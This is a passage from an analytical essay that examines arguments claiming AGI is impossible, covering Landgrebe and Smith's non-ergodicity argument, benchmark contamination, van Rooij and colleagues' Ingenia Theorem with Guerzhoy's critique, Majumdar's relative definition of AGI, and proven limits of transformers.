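If the player stakes a quarter of their wealth each round, heads multiplies it by 1.125 and tails by 0.9, so *g* is √(1.125 × 0.9), or about 1.006. Wealth grows by about 0.6% a round, and the player with fifty heads in a hundred rounds ends up with £186. A quarter is the best possible stake, and any stake above a half loses money over time. *Optimal leverage from non-ergodicity* (2009) derives the general principle, known to investors as the Kelly criterion, of choosing the stake that maximises growth over time instead of the average over all possible outcomes.

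The rule works because the gamble is non-ergodic in wealth but ergodic in changes in the logarithm of wealth. Wealth is multiplied each round, so its logarithm goes up or down by an amount that doesn't depend on how rich the player is. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) shows that the average of these changes over time converges to their expected value, so that value can guide a decision. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) generalises this by using a transformation of wealth that restores ergodicity, which is the logarithm when gains multiply and wealth itself when they add up.

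People seem to adapt to the difference as well. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2019) reports an experiment in which participants avoided risk more when gains and losses were proportional to their wealth than when they were fixed amounts. Their choices were close to those that maximise growth over time. So for this one non-ergodic process, a formula and human judgement lead to much the same behaviour.

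Landgrebe and Smith rightly warn that the gamble does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack its recurrent patterns. The quarter-stake rule depends on a fair coin and fixed payouts. If the payout for heads fell without notice, a quarter might be too much to stake. But the warning also means that non-ergodicity alone can't make a process unmanageable for a computer. The argument has to rest on the absence of any stable pattern that a program could find and use, and without such a pattern people would have no basis for their decisions either.

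### From "no guarantee" to "impossible"

Landgrebe and Smith also have a better argument, which does not require a machine to copy the brain. It concerns learning from data. Suppose a program *f* has to predict an answer *y* from an input *x*, and a loss function ℓ scores how wrong each prediction is. Training looks for a program with a low average loss on *n* examples,

*R̂*(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>), *y*<sub>*i*</sub>).

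In use, the loss that matters is the expected loss on new cases, *R*(*f*). The training loss is a good estimate of *R*(*f*) if the new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples, meaning that each kind of case is as likely as before. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this never happens in human life, because people and their surroundings keep producing new behaviour. The training data is then always a sample of a world that has since changed, so a low training loss doesn't guarantee good performance in future. *Your Book Review* quotes the book as saying that samples come from a "constantly changing, evasive distribution".

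This is a serious point about reliability. A driving program trained only in Arizona might be dangerous in snow, and no one could tell this from its excellent record in Arizona. However, concluding from this that AGI is impossible requires several further steps.

A change of distribution is different from non-ergodicity. A program could be trained on thousands of runs with the two bent coins and then given a new run. The process is non-ergodic, but the new run comes from the same distribution as the old ones, and after ten tosses the program would almost certainly identify which coin was being tossed. A distribution can also change for reasons unrelated to ergodicity, as when a program trained on daytime photographs is used at night.

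Nor does every change of distribution remove the guarantee. Let the loss lie between 0 and 1, and let *δ* be the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any event. Then

*R*<sub>new</sub>(*f*) ≤ *R*<sub>old</sub>(*f*) + *δ*.

If a program errs on 2% of cases and *δ* is 0.05, it will err on at most 7% of the new ones. The bound is useless if *δ* is close to 1, and in an open world nobody knows what *δ* is. Landgrebe and Smith care about that case, but to establish it they need to show more than that the two distributions differ.

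A program can succeed on new inputs even when nothing guarantees that it will. Suppose two programs are trained to add using numbers below a thousand, and both get every training example right. One has stored a table of the answers, while the other has learned to add digit by digit and carry. Given numbers in the millions, the first always fails and the second always succeeds. Because their training scores are identical, those scores can't guarantee success on larger numbers, but the second program succeeds anyway.

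"A low training loss does not guarantee success" means that some programs with a low training loss will fail on new cases. To rule out AGI, Landgrebe and Smith must show that every program anyone could build will fail. Inferring this from the lack of a guarantee is a scope shift.

As it stands, Landgrebe and Smith's argument would also rule out human intelligence. They write that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this is what they call intelligence. But a person's experience is also a finite sample of the past, with no guarantee that the future will resemble it. If the lack of a guarantee made adequate responses impossible, people could not give them either.

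Landgrebe and Smith could answer that the brain manages because it is itself a complex system. That distinguishes brains from computers, but it doesn't explain how being a complex system helps, since a hurricane is also driven, chaotic and non-ergodic and doesn't solve problems.

Simon also questions how well people cope. Individuals do not do very well against hurricanes and stock-market crashes, and computer models, though flawed, may be the best tools people have for dealing with hurricanes. If using flawed approximations counts as coping, machines may be able to cope in the same way, and if it doesn't, people don't cope either. Landgrebe and Smith agreed that the argument from coping, as Simon had set it out, was flawed, but said it was his argument, not theirs. But their 2026 paper contrasts brains that respond well to non-ergodic processes with mathematical models that cannot capture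 those processes, and Simon's question applies to that contrast too.

### Rapaport's reply

Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, distinguishes two claims that he thinks Landgrebe and Smith conflate. The "Epistemic Cannot" is the claim that no mathematical method known today can model complex systems, and the "Logical Cannot" is the claim that no such method could exist. Landgrebe and Smith assert the second but, according to Rapaport, give evidence only for the first. He points to passages in which they say that complex systems cannot be modelled by any "known type" of mathematical model or any "existing form of mathematics", which does not rule out new ones.

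Landgrebe and Smith argue that new mathematics for modelling the mind would require discoveries more far-reaching than the calculus of Newton and Leibniz, and that eminent physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought such an advance impossible. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and observes that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either. By comparison, mathematicians prove that no program can solve the halting problem by assuming that one does and deriving a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith derive no contradiction from the assumption that an AGI exists.

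The comparison with perpetual motion has a similar weakness. Conservation of energy rules out a machine that does work forever without fuel, and nothing known to exist breaks that law. Landgrebe and Smith name no comparable law that an AGI would break but a human brain does not.

In the 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith still describe their claim as universal: no machine will ever achieve AGI. Yet when they discuss the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, on which a suitable computer could simulate any finite physical system, they say their view is compatible with simulability in principle. They assert instead the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models. To support a claim of practical impossibility, they would need to estimate what each way of building an AGI would require. Their only estimate is for an exact simulation of a brain, which would involve specifying the state of about 10<sup>26</sup>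 interacting particles. This is a good reason to expect that nobody will build an AGI that way, but it doesn't apply to a language model, which does not track the particles of anyone's brain.

Rapaport's other objection is that an AGI need not be perfect. Landgrebe and Smith say that self-driving cars need the reliability of mathematical proof. Rapaport replies that human drivers don't have it, and that what matters is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents overall. Landgrebe and Smith also cite a computer that responds to an urgent cry for help with a routine question, or misses a pun. But people under pressure also ask such questions, and many people miss puns. Rapaport adds that partial models may be necessary as well as a shortcut, because a mind that attended to everything would be too overwhelmed to act. He compares the book's argument to saying that the only way to reach the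 moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough.

Landgrebe and Smith answered that their argument does not depend on perfection. They claim that people's mathematical abilities are insufficient to model any complex system, even a foraging parrot that deals with a new situation at the first attempt, and that nobody knows how to emulate this at any level of exactness. If that is their claim, it is hard to reconcile with what they accept elsewhere. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they grant that computers can create partial emulations of complex systems, as a weather forecast does of the weather, and in the 2026 paper they describe language models as partial models too. The disagreement is then about how good a partial model can become. Rapaport doesn't prove that one can become good enough for AGI. He argues only that Landgrebe and Smith have not shown that it can't.

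The book gives one reason to think that approximations must fail. In a passage quoted by Rapaport, it says that the results of an approximate model of a complex system "will deviate exponentially from reality". This is true of long forecasts of chaotic systems. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, it is 128 times as large after a fortnight. But if the forecaster takes new measurements each day, the error never grows by more than about 40% before she corrects it. Drivers likewise keep watching the traffic and updating their predictions. A machine that acts in the world can do the same, so exponential error limits how far ahead it can plan in detail, as it does for people.

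### The evidence from benchmarks

Many people believe AGI is possible because AI systems score higher every year on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). The second half of the 2026 paper is an attack on this evidence, and much of the attack is justified.

The main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 programming problems taken from real bug reports and change requests in public software projects. A model passes a problem if its change to the code satisfies the project's own tests. Leading models eventually scored near 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a smaller, hand-checked set. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting Verified scores. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. They also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory,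 which suggests that the problems were in their training data.

Landgrebe and Smith conclude that SWE-bench Verified overstated what the models could do. Memorised solutions would raise the scores, but some of the flawed tests lowered them by rejecting code that worked. The audit therefore shows that the scores were unreliable, but not how much too high they were, or even that every model's score was too high.

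Landgrebe and Smith also cite SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark designed to limit contamination, the leakage of test problems into training data. Leading models scored about 23% on it when it appeared in 2025, while comparable models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. They acknowledge that the new problems are longer and harder, so contamination accounts for only part of the gap. The scores of 2025 models also can't establish a limit on later ones.

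Other kinds of test have defects too. Deng and colleagues found that some commercial models could fill in answer options that the researchers had hidden from multiple-choice questions, which is hard to explain unless the questions were in the models' training data. A review of 55 studies concluded that no method of detecting such contamination works consistently. When language models grade other models, they tend to score longer answers higher. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best version's score.

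Landgrebe and Smith connect these problems with Goodhart's law, usually stated as the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They are careful to say that flawed benchmarks weaken the evidence for general intelligence in machines but are not evidence that it is impossible, and they note that models keep improving on tests that resist contamination, though more modestly. They are less careful about software written with AI, which they say has very high error rates and causes outages. In a footnote to the same passage, they concede that language models are "very effective and efficient" for programming if people review the output carefully.

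### A prediction about unfamiliar inputs

Landgrebe and Smith do make one prediction that benchmarks could test. They expect tests built from constantly renewed, unpublished material to show that machines can't cope with sequences of tokens (words and fragments of words) that are absent from their training data. They think *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper on how language models handle puzzles, already makes this obvious.

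Taken literally, the prediction is false. Most prompts of more than a few sentences have never appeared before, and language models answer them every day. The prediction is more plausible if it means unfamiliar kinds of problem, and two benchmarks provide evidence about that version.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive environments similar to video games, in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best leading model scored 0.50% when the benchmark was released in March 2026. According to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard harness, the software that connects each model to the games in the same way. It scored 99.9% with a different harness, which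 used features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very difficult mathematics problems compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026. The two scores are not strictly comparable, since the first is for the original 50 problems and the second is for a corrected set of 43. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes the corrections, which dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

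These results count against the prediction but don't refute it. Once a benchmark's format is public, developers can train models on similar games or problems, so a model may have been trained on the same kind of problem, even if not on the problem itself. The standard score on ARC-AGI-3 is also still well below that of people, and the ARC Prize Foundation does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is an AGI. But a rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months would be surprising if no trained model could handle unfamiliar environments.

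Landgrebe and Smith could also reply that games and mathematics problems have fixed rules and are therefore logic systems, which their argument allows machines to handle well. But their prediction was about inputs missing from the training data, not about open-ended surroundings, so they would have to restate it. A fair test of the restated prediction would use tasks such as running a busy kitchen or calming a frightened child, and both sides would have to agree beforehand on what counts as unfamiliar and how well an ordinary person does.

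## The claimed proof that human-like AI cannot be learned from data

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue that engineers could not use machine learning to find a program that behaves as people do, because the search would take an astronomical amount of time and data however good the methods became. They present a proof of this, which they call the Ingenia Theorem. Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, who deny that anyone could write a program that models the mind, they accept for the sake of argument that thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that such a program exists.

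Such a proof would be stronger than any survey of current systems, because it would cover methods nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues infer from their proof that AI systems built in the next few decades are extremely unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one coherent part of it, and they call such systems "decoys". The proof does establish a limit on learning from arbitrary data, but their conclusion is about learning from data produced by people.

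### Dr Ingenia's problem

Dr Ingenia is an imaginary engineer who wants to build a human-like AI from records of human behaviour. Each record pairs a situation with something a person did in it. Van Rooij and colleagues make the job as easy as they can. The records contain no errors, and Dr Ingenia can keep collecting more. She can freely use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. The method needs only a small chance of producing a program that does slightly better than guessing.

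They argue that if the job is infeasible even under these conditions, it must be infeasible for real engineers, who work with messy data scraped from the internet. This reasoning is legitimate as long as the imaginary job is not harder than the real one in some other way.

The formal version of the problem uses these symbols:

- *s* is a situation, written as a string of *n* zeros and ones, so *n* measures how complicated situations can be.
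- *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*<sub>*s*</sub> is the set of behaviours that people might show in situation *s*.
- *D* is the probability distribution from which the pairs of situations and behaviours come.
- *A* is the program that Dr Ingenia ends up with, and *K* is the greatest length it can have, given the memory available.
- *δ*(*n*) and *ε*(*n*) are small quantities that may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than 1/*n*<sup>*d*</sup> for some fixed number *d*. Van Rooij and colleagues call such quantities "non-negligible".

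The problem, which they call AI-by-Learning, is as follows. Given *K* and a way of sampling from *D*, find a program *A* of length at most *K* that, with probability at least *δ*(*n*), satisfies

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*<sub>*s*</sub>] ≥ |*B*<sub>*s*</sub>| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*).

The left side is the probability that *A* does something human-like in a situation drawn from *D*. The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing. If two of eight possible behaviours are human-like in each situation, guessing succeeds 25% of the time. With *n* = 100 and *ε*(*n*) = 1/*n*<sup>2</sup>, *A* needs to succeed only 25.01% of the time.

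A method is tractable if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*<sup>3</sup>. The theorem is that no tractable method solves AI-by-Learning. Van Rooij and colleagues allow *A* to run quickly, so the only difficulty is finding it.

### The reduction

The proof depends on the theory of NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. A sudoku, Quanta Magazine's (2023) example, is easy to check once filled in, but solving it can take many trials. P is the class of problems that are quick to solve. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

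The Ingenia Theorem assumes that no fast method can solve NP-hard problems, not even one that makes random choices and occasionally errs. Most experts believe this, but nobody has proved it.

To show that a new problem is hard, computer scientists usually give a reduction. They show that anyone who could solve the new problem quickly could also solve an old one that they already know to be hard. Van Rooij and colleagues start from an old problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives a whole number *k* and samples of pairs (*x*, *y*), in which *x* is a string of *n* zeros and ones and *y* is a single zero or one. The solver also receives a promise that one of two things is true:

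1. Some fast program of length at most *k* always predicts *y* correctly from *x*.
2. No program of length at most *k* predicts *y* correctly with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2<sup>*q*</sup>, where *q* = *n*<sup>1−*c*</sup> and *c* is a constant between 0 and 1.

The task is to tell which case holds. For *n* = 10,000 and *c* = 1/2, the advantage over a coin toss in the second case is less than one in 10<sup>30</sup>, so the choice is between a perfect program and effectively none. Telling these apart is hard because a short program can produce labels that look like coin tosses to anyone who does not have the program. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is NP-hard.

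Suppose now that someone had a fast method *M* for AI-by-Learning. They could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance like this:

1. Treat each *x* as a situation and each *y* as the right behaviour in it, and set *K* equal to *k*. Guessing then succeeds half the time.
2. Run *M* on samples to get a program *A*.
3. Test *A* on fresh samples and count its correct answers.
4. Repeat the second and third steps many times and keep the program with the best score.
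5. Answer "perfect" if that program clearly beats a coin toss, and "chance" if it doesn't.

If a perfect program exists, *M* has some chance of success on every run. Even if that chance is only 1%, the probability that 500 runs all fail is below 1%. If no program does better than chance, the best of the 500 will not pass the test. The procedure is fast if *M* is fast, so a fast *M* would give a fast solution to an NP-hard problem. If there are no such solutions, no fast *M* exists.

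Van Rooij and colleagues admit that Perfect-vs-Chance is "somewhat unnatural" and has no special connection with human thought. Many good reductions start from artificial problems, so this is not in itself an objection. But a reduction must turn every case of the old problem into a genuine case of the new one.

### Two meanings of *D*

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that this reduction does not meet that condition. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce *D* as the distribution of what people do in different situations. In the reduction, however, *D* is whatever distribution the case of Perfect-vs-Chance supplies. The only restriction is that a computer can sample from it quickly. Guerzhoy quotes the proof's appendix as requiring *M* to learn "regardless of the distribution *D*".

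The proof would not rule out a method that is good at learning human behaviour but useless on these other distributions. The two statements compare as follows, where *H* is the distribution of human behaviour.

| | What the proof establishes | What van Rooij and colleagues conclude |
|---|---|---|
| In words | For every fast learning method, there is some distribution that it fails to learn. | Every fast learning method fails to learn the distribution of human behaviour. |
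| In symbols | ∀*M* ∃*D* ¬Learns(*M*, *D*) | ∀*M* ¬Learns(*M*, *H*) |

The step from the left column to the right is a scope shift, because it replaces "some distribution", which may differ from method to method, with one particular distribution that is absent from the proof. Guerzhoy adds that the left-hand statement was already roughly familiar, because computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions cannot be learned from examples.

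Encryption can illustrate what an unlearnable distribution is like. Suppose a man answers every question with "yes" or "no" by encrypting the question with a secret key and reading off one digit of the result. He can work out each answer quickly, but if the encryption is secure, an observer without the key who has heard a million of his answers can still predict the next one no better than chance. Guerzhoy gives distributions of this kind as examples that are easy to sample but impossible to learn, and notes that nobody has shown that they arise naturally in human behaviour.

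The restriction to distributions that a computer can sample quickly does not help much either, because it still allows distributions whose most common "behaviours" are strings of gibberish that no person would produce. Guerzhoy takes van Rooij and colleagues to regard the restriction as significant.

Read literally, the right-hand statement is false under van Rooij and colleagues' own assumptions. They grant that some program *A* imitates people well enough, so one possible method ignores the data and prints *A*. This method is very fast, and Dr Ingenia may use any method, known or unknown. Nobody knows which program to print, but the method's existence shows that a hardness result of this type applies only where a single method must handle a whole range of distributions.

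The mistake also undermines the claim that Dr Ingenia's problem is easier than the one real engineers face. Van Rooij and colleagues made the problem easier by removing noise from the data and lowering the standard of success, but they also required a method that works on every distribution, which may make it far harder. Guerzhoy concludes that the theorem gives no lower bound on the difficulty of learning from people.

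Two further claims by van Rooij and colleagues fail for the same reason, since both depend on the theorem being about human behaviour. They extend their result to single capacities such as language and perception, arguing that each of these already deals with an unlimited range of situations. They also argue that engineers cannot build human-like cognition piece by piece, because joining the pieces would amount to solving AI-by-Learning quickly.

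### Easy cases of hard problems

If the proof showed that human-like AI is out of reach, it would show the same about tasks that computers have already learned. Guerzhoy's example is ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with labels for what they show. Replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels of ImageNet photographs" throughout the proof changes none of the mathematics. The proof would then imply that no tractable method can learn to classify those photographs, but neural networks have done so since 2012.

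The proof does not depend on people being able to deal with situations of any kind, though a defender might cite this as a difference from ImageNet, which has a fixed set of labels. The reduction uses only two behaviours, zero and one. Guerzhoy also gives a simpler example, learning to tell dark images from bright ones, which works for images of any size. A program can do this by comparing the average brightness of an image's pixels with a fixed number.

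The underlying error is to assume that a special case of a problem is hard because the problem is hard in general. Guerzhoy compares it to a mistake about satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether a set of yes-or-no choices can meet a list of conditions. SAT is NP-complete, so it is considered hard in general, but it is easy when each condition involves at most two choices. For example, a host might have to invite Ann or Bob, but be unable to invite both Bob and Carol. Leaving Ann out forces the host to invite Bob, which rules out Carol. A computer can quickly follow such chains and check whether any of them ends in a contradiction. The host's problem is therefore tractable even though SAT is NP-complete.

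Complexity theorists call this type of result a worst-case result. It guarantees that a given method fails on some cases, but those may not be the cases people care about. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, observes that AI and other advances have brought most of the good consequences people expected from P = NP, while codes remain unbroken. Good codes are designed to be hard to break, whereas many of the scheduling and routing problems businesses face are not hard cases.

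Language models also provide direct evidence that human behaviour is not a hard case by the theorem's very low standard. Suppose that one human situation in a thousand consists of reading a message of a few hundred words and typing a reply. Such a message is roughly ten thousand zeros and ones long, so *n* is about 10,000. A random string of letters is almost never a reply that a person might send. If a language model produces such a reply only half the time, and does nothing human-like in any other situation, it still beats chance by one in 2,000. That is five times 1/*n*, a margin that already counts as non-negligible.

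Van Rooij and colleagues could say that the theorem concerns how the difficulty grows with the size of the problem, so success at one size does not contradict it. They do allow that the problem may be solvable for trivially simple situations. This reply is mathematically correct, but a theorem about growth does not establish the size at which the problem becomes too hard to solve in practice, so it can't show that situations of human complexity are beyond that size. Still, beating chance at answering messages is very far from general intelligence, so this evidence does not show how far learning can go.

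### Three inputs and eight functions

Human behaviour has structure that an arbitrary distribution lacks. Chess players mostly make legal moves, for example, and a learner that assumes there are rules can work them out from fewer games than one that treats every move as equally likely. Such assumptions make up a learner's inductive bias, which is whatever leads it to prefer one prediction over another when the data allow both. The first networks to do well on ImageNet were convolutional networks, which detect the same small patterns all over a picture. This bias is useful for photographs because a cat looks much the same wherever it appears in the picture.

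The no-free-lunch theorem shows that no bias is best for every possible problem. A small example shows why. Each of three inputs, *a*, *b* and *c*, has the label 0 or 1, so there are 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 possible functions from inputs to labels. A learner sees the labels of *a* and *b* and has to predict the label of *c*. One learner, the copier, predicts that *c* has the same label as *b*, and another, the contrarian, predicts the opposite.

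| Label of *a* (seen) | Label of *b* (seen) | Label of *c* (unseen) | Copier | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |

Each learner is right about *c* for four of the eight functions, and the same holds for any other rule. Whatever the two seen labels are, exactly two functions fit them, and these disagree about *c*, so any prediction is right for one and wrong for the other.

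It follows, as lecture notes from UBC, the University of British Columbia, put it, that every learning algorithm fails on at least one distribution.

The average gives all eight functions the same weight. Suppose instead that the inputs are the times 9:00, 9:01 and 9:02, and that the label is 1 if it is raining. Rain seldom starts or stops within a given minute, so in most places the four functions in which *c* has the same label as *b* account for nearly all mornings. If they account for 98%, the copier is right 98% of the time and the contrarian 2%. The theorem is still true, but a learner that faces a single structured world needs a bias that suits that world, and its failures in the others don't matter.

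Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem is deeper than the result in the worked case, where the learner lacks information because the labels of *a* and *b* leave the label of *c* open. In Perfect-vs-Chance, the samples can contain enough information to pick out a program that is almost always right, and the obstacle is the time needed to find it among as many as 2<sup>*k*</sup> candidates. But both results have the same limitation, because they cover a range of possible worlds without singling out the actual one.

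It is uncertain whether engineers can find a bias that suits the full range of human behaviour. Guerzhoy accepts that people may not know of one and may never find one, and says only that, to his knowledge, nobody has proved that finding one is mathematically impossible. Children learn to behave like the people around them from a limited number of examples, so their brains must supply a bias good enough for this. How much of that bias engineers could build into a machine, or replace with more data, is an empirical question.

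### Possible in principle

Van Rooij and colleagues are right that a program can exist without anyone being able to find it, a point that enthusiasts for AGI often overlook. They quote Jerry Fodor: "Flying pigs are also possible in principle." Someone who believes that the mind is a computation and concludes that AGI must be on its way has confused two of the senses of "possible".

"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" directs much of its criticism at companies that call AGI inevitable. It argues that a search is bound to succeed in practice only if there is a feasible way to carry it out, and that nobody has shown there is one for AGI. This objection is sound even without the theorem. Guerzhoy agrees that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable, and he does not claim to show that human behaviour is learnable. He concludes that the published proof does not settle the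 matter either way.

Van Rooij and colleagues also cite studies in which AI systems that looked human-like in loose tests behaved quite differently in stricter ones. These studies are evidence about the systems they tested. But van Rooij and colleagues also claim that anyone who finds an AI very human-like cannot have tested it critically enough. That would follow if the theorem applied to human behaviour. Without the theorem, an AI could pass or fail a strict test, and a pass would be evidence against their claim.

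Nature has already produced human beings, which counts against the claimed proof. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) points out that if a physical process made people, and making such creatures is intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt that P and NP differ than to believe in such a coincidence. A less dramatic possibility is that producing human-like minds was never one of the hard cases. However, evolution had billions of years and an enormous number of organisms. Its success shows that a planet's resources are enough to produce human-like minds, but leaves open whether a company could do it with a data centre.

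By 2026 Guerzhoy was citing his critique as published in Computational Brain & Behavior, which had also published the original proof. Van Rooij and Guest restated their position that year in an article on traps for psychologists who work with AI. They list treating AI systems as minds as one trap and treating them as theories as another. To avoid the second, they say, researchers should realise that such systems are decoys, that prediction is not explanation, and that "AI systems cannot scale". The point about prediction is a good one and doesn't depend on complexity theory, since a program that predicts what people will say may work quite differently from the way they do. But the Ingenia Theorem does not establish the claim about scaling.

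### What a repaired proof would need

A proof would first need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. The definition would have to cover a family of distributions, because for any single distribution a method could simply print the right program without learning from data. The family might be the behaviour of all the people who could grow up in all the societies that humans could form, and it would have to exclude distributions that no human population would produce. Nobody has such a definition, and Guerzhoy doubts that a reduction could be proved without one.

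The next step would be to turn every case of some hard problem into a member of that family. People's ability to follow instructions might seem to make this easy. If someone follows a recipe for encryption with pencil and paper, their answers will be as hard to predict as any code. If human behaviour includes carrying out arbitrary algorithms, perhaps it includes the hard cases after all.

Guerzhoy raises several difficulties for this idea. People have little working memory, so they do long calculations on paper. If the records include what they write down along the way, the calculation may be much easier to learn. Without these steps, the task may be impossible for an uninteresting reason. A one-time pad is a cipher that mixes a message with a random secret key that is used only once. No person or machine can learn to predict its output without seeing the key, so a machine's failure to do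 so doesn't show that it lacks human intelligence.

It is also unclear whether people carry out arbitrary algorithms. They may use only known algorithms and close variants of them. If the training data contained a program for each of these, a learner could use that program instead of reconstructing it from examples of its output. Guerzhoy adds that no one has written code that reproduces human behaviour in general, or shown that anyone could. His point is about the complicated algorithms that would have to supply the hard cases.

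A repaired proof would then have to address inductive bias by showing that even methods designed around facts about people, their languages and their surroundings fail on the family in question. Finally, to support van Rooij and colleagues' forecast for the next few decades, it would have to show that the problem is already hard at the complexity of ordinary human situations, and in enough of them to matter, since a method that fails on only one situation in a billion could still be generally intelligent.

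A proof that met all these conditions would be a major result about humans as well as machines. None of the conditions is obviously impossible to meet, so such a proof may be possible, but it would require much cognitive science that does not yet exist.

### General with respect to what?

The double use of *D* shows how much depends on which situations a learner has to deal with. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, builds this into the definition of AGI. On this account nobody can say simply that a system *A* is an AGI. The full statement is

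AGI(*A* | *T*, *μ*, *Π*, *B*),

where *T* is a family of tasks, *μ* is a probability distribution that fixes how often each task comes up, *Π* is a measure of performance, and *B* is a budget of computing power, memory, examples, time and use of tools. (This *B* has nothing to do with the set of behaviours in Dr Ingenia's problem.) To qualify, a system must meet nine conditions. The most basic is breadth, which requires that

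Pr[*Π*(*τ*, *A*; *B*) ≥ *θ*] ≥ 1 − *δ*

for a task *τ* drawn from *μ*. In words, the system must reach the performance level *θ* on all but a fraction *δ* of the tasks it meets. Other conditions require it to adapt to a new task within the budget, to benefit from earlier tasks and to judge its own chances of success accurately.

Whether a system counts as an AGI can depend on the distribution of tasks it is given. Suppose that a system succeeds at 95% of translation tasks and 40% of repair tasks, and that an AGI must succeed at 85% of its tasks. If nine tasks in ten are translations, the system succeeds at 89.5% and passes. If nine in ten are repairs, the same system succeeds at 45.5% and fails. Majumdar concludes that a claim that some system is an AGI is underdetermined unless it specifies a distribution or a definite class of distributions.

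The claim "no machine can be generally intelligent" is as incomplete as "this machine is generally intelligent" until someone specifies the tasks, how often each comes up and what resources the machine may use. AGI is usually defined by the range of intellectual tasks that humans can do, which gives a family of tasks but no distribution over it. Someone who argues that AGI is impossible can't just choose the distribution that is hardest for machines, any more than a company can choose the tasks its product does best.

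But Majumdar goes too far in calling forecasts of AGI "category errors" when they don't specify the distribution. A system that succeeded at 95% of translation tasks and 90% of repair tasks would pass the 85% standard whatever the mix, so nobody would need to settle the mix first. People who disagree about the exact distribution may still agree on whether a system passes under every distribution that any of them considers reasonable, and Majumdar allows for a class of distributions. The paper also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can stop a system from being an AGI, but its proof covers only changes larger than the failure rate *δ* that the definition tolerates. A system with some margin would still qualify after small changes.

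Majumdar rejects definitions that demand success on every task in a family, because adding one hard enough task would then disqualify any system. The Ingenia Theorem similarly requires learning methods to cope with every distribution that a computer can sample quickly. Engineers sometimes expect much the same of their own products. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025), a paper on exact learning, infers from the extensive work on failures with unfamiliar data that developers expect their systems to handle new data wherever it comes from. It adds that this is clearly impossible in general.

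## From proven limits of transformers to limits of AI systems

Van Rooij and colleagues meant their theorem to cover every method of learning. Computer scientists have also proved limits on one design, the transformer, the neural network behind almost all current language models. For example, under a standard assumption, a transformer that has to answer immediately cannot keep track of a ball under shuffled cups if the list of shuffles is long enough. Anyone who infers from such results that AGI is impossible makes two scope shifts. One is from a single run of a trained model to a deployed system that runs the model thousands of times with notes and tools, and the other is from transformers to all machines.

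### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A transformer receives a text as a sequence of *n* tokens and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that also encodes the token's position. The vectors then go through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a step called attention gives position *i* the weighted sum Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *α*<sub>*ij*</sub> *v*<sub>*j*</sub>, where *v*<sub>*j*</sub> is information from position *j* and the weight *α*<sub>*ij*</sub> is large if the vectors at the two positions match well. A small network then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the next token. To produce longer text, the computer adds this token to the input and runs the network again, as Kolaitis and Sengupta explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

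The computer can process all positions within a layer at the same time, which makes transformers fast to train. It also means that a transformer with eighty layers does eighty rounds of computation to produce each token, whether the input has a hundred tokens or a hundred thousand.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that, in a single pass, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited precision can compute only functions in a class called TC<sup>0</sup>. Limited precision here means that the number of binary digits in each value grows only with the logarithm of the input length *n*. A problem is in TC<sup>0</sup> if circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve it, where the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of *n* and each gate checks whether at least a set number of its inputs are 1. *Transformers in Uniform TC<sup>0</sup>* (2024)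 extends the result to far higher precision than is practical.

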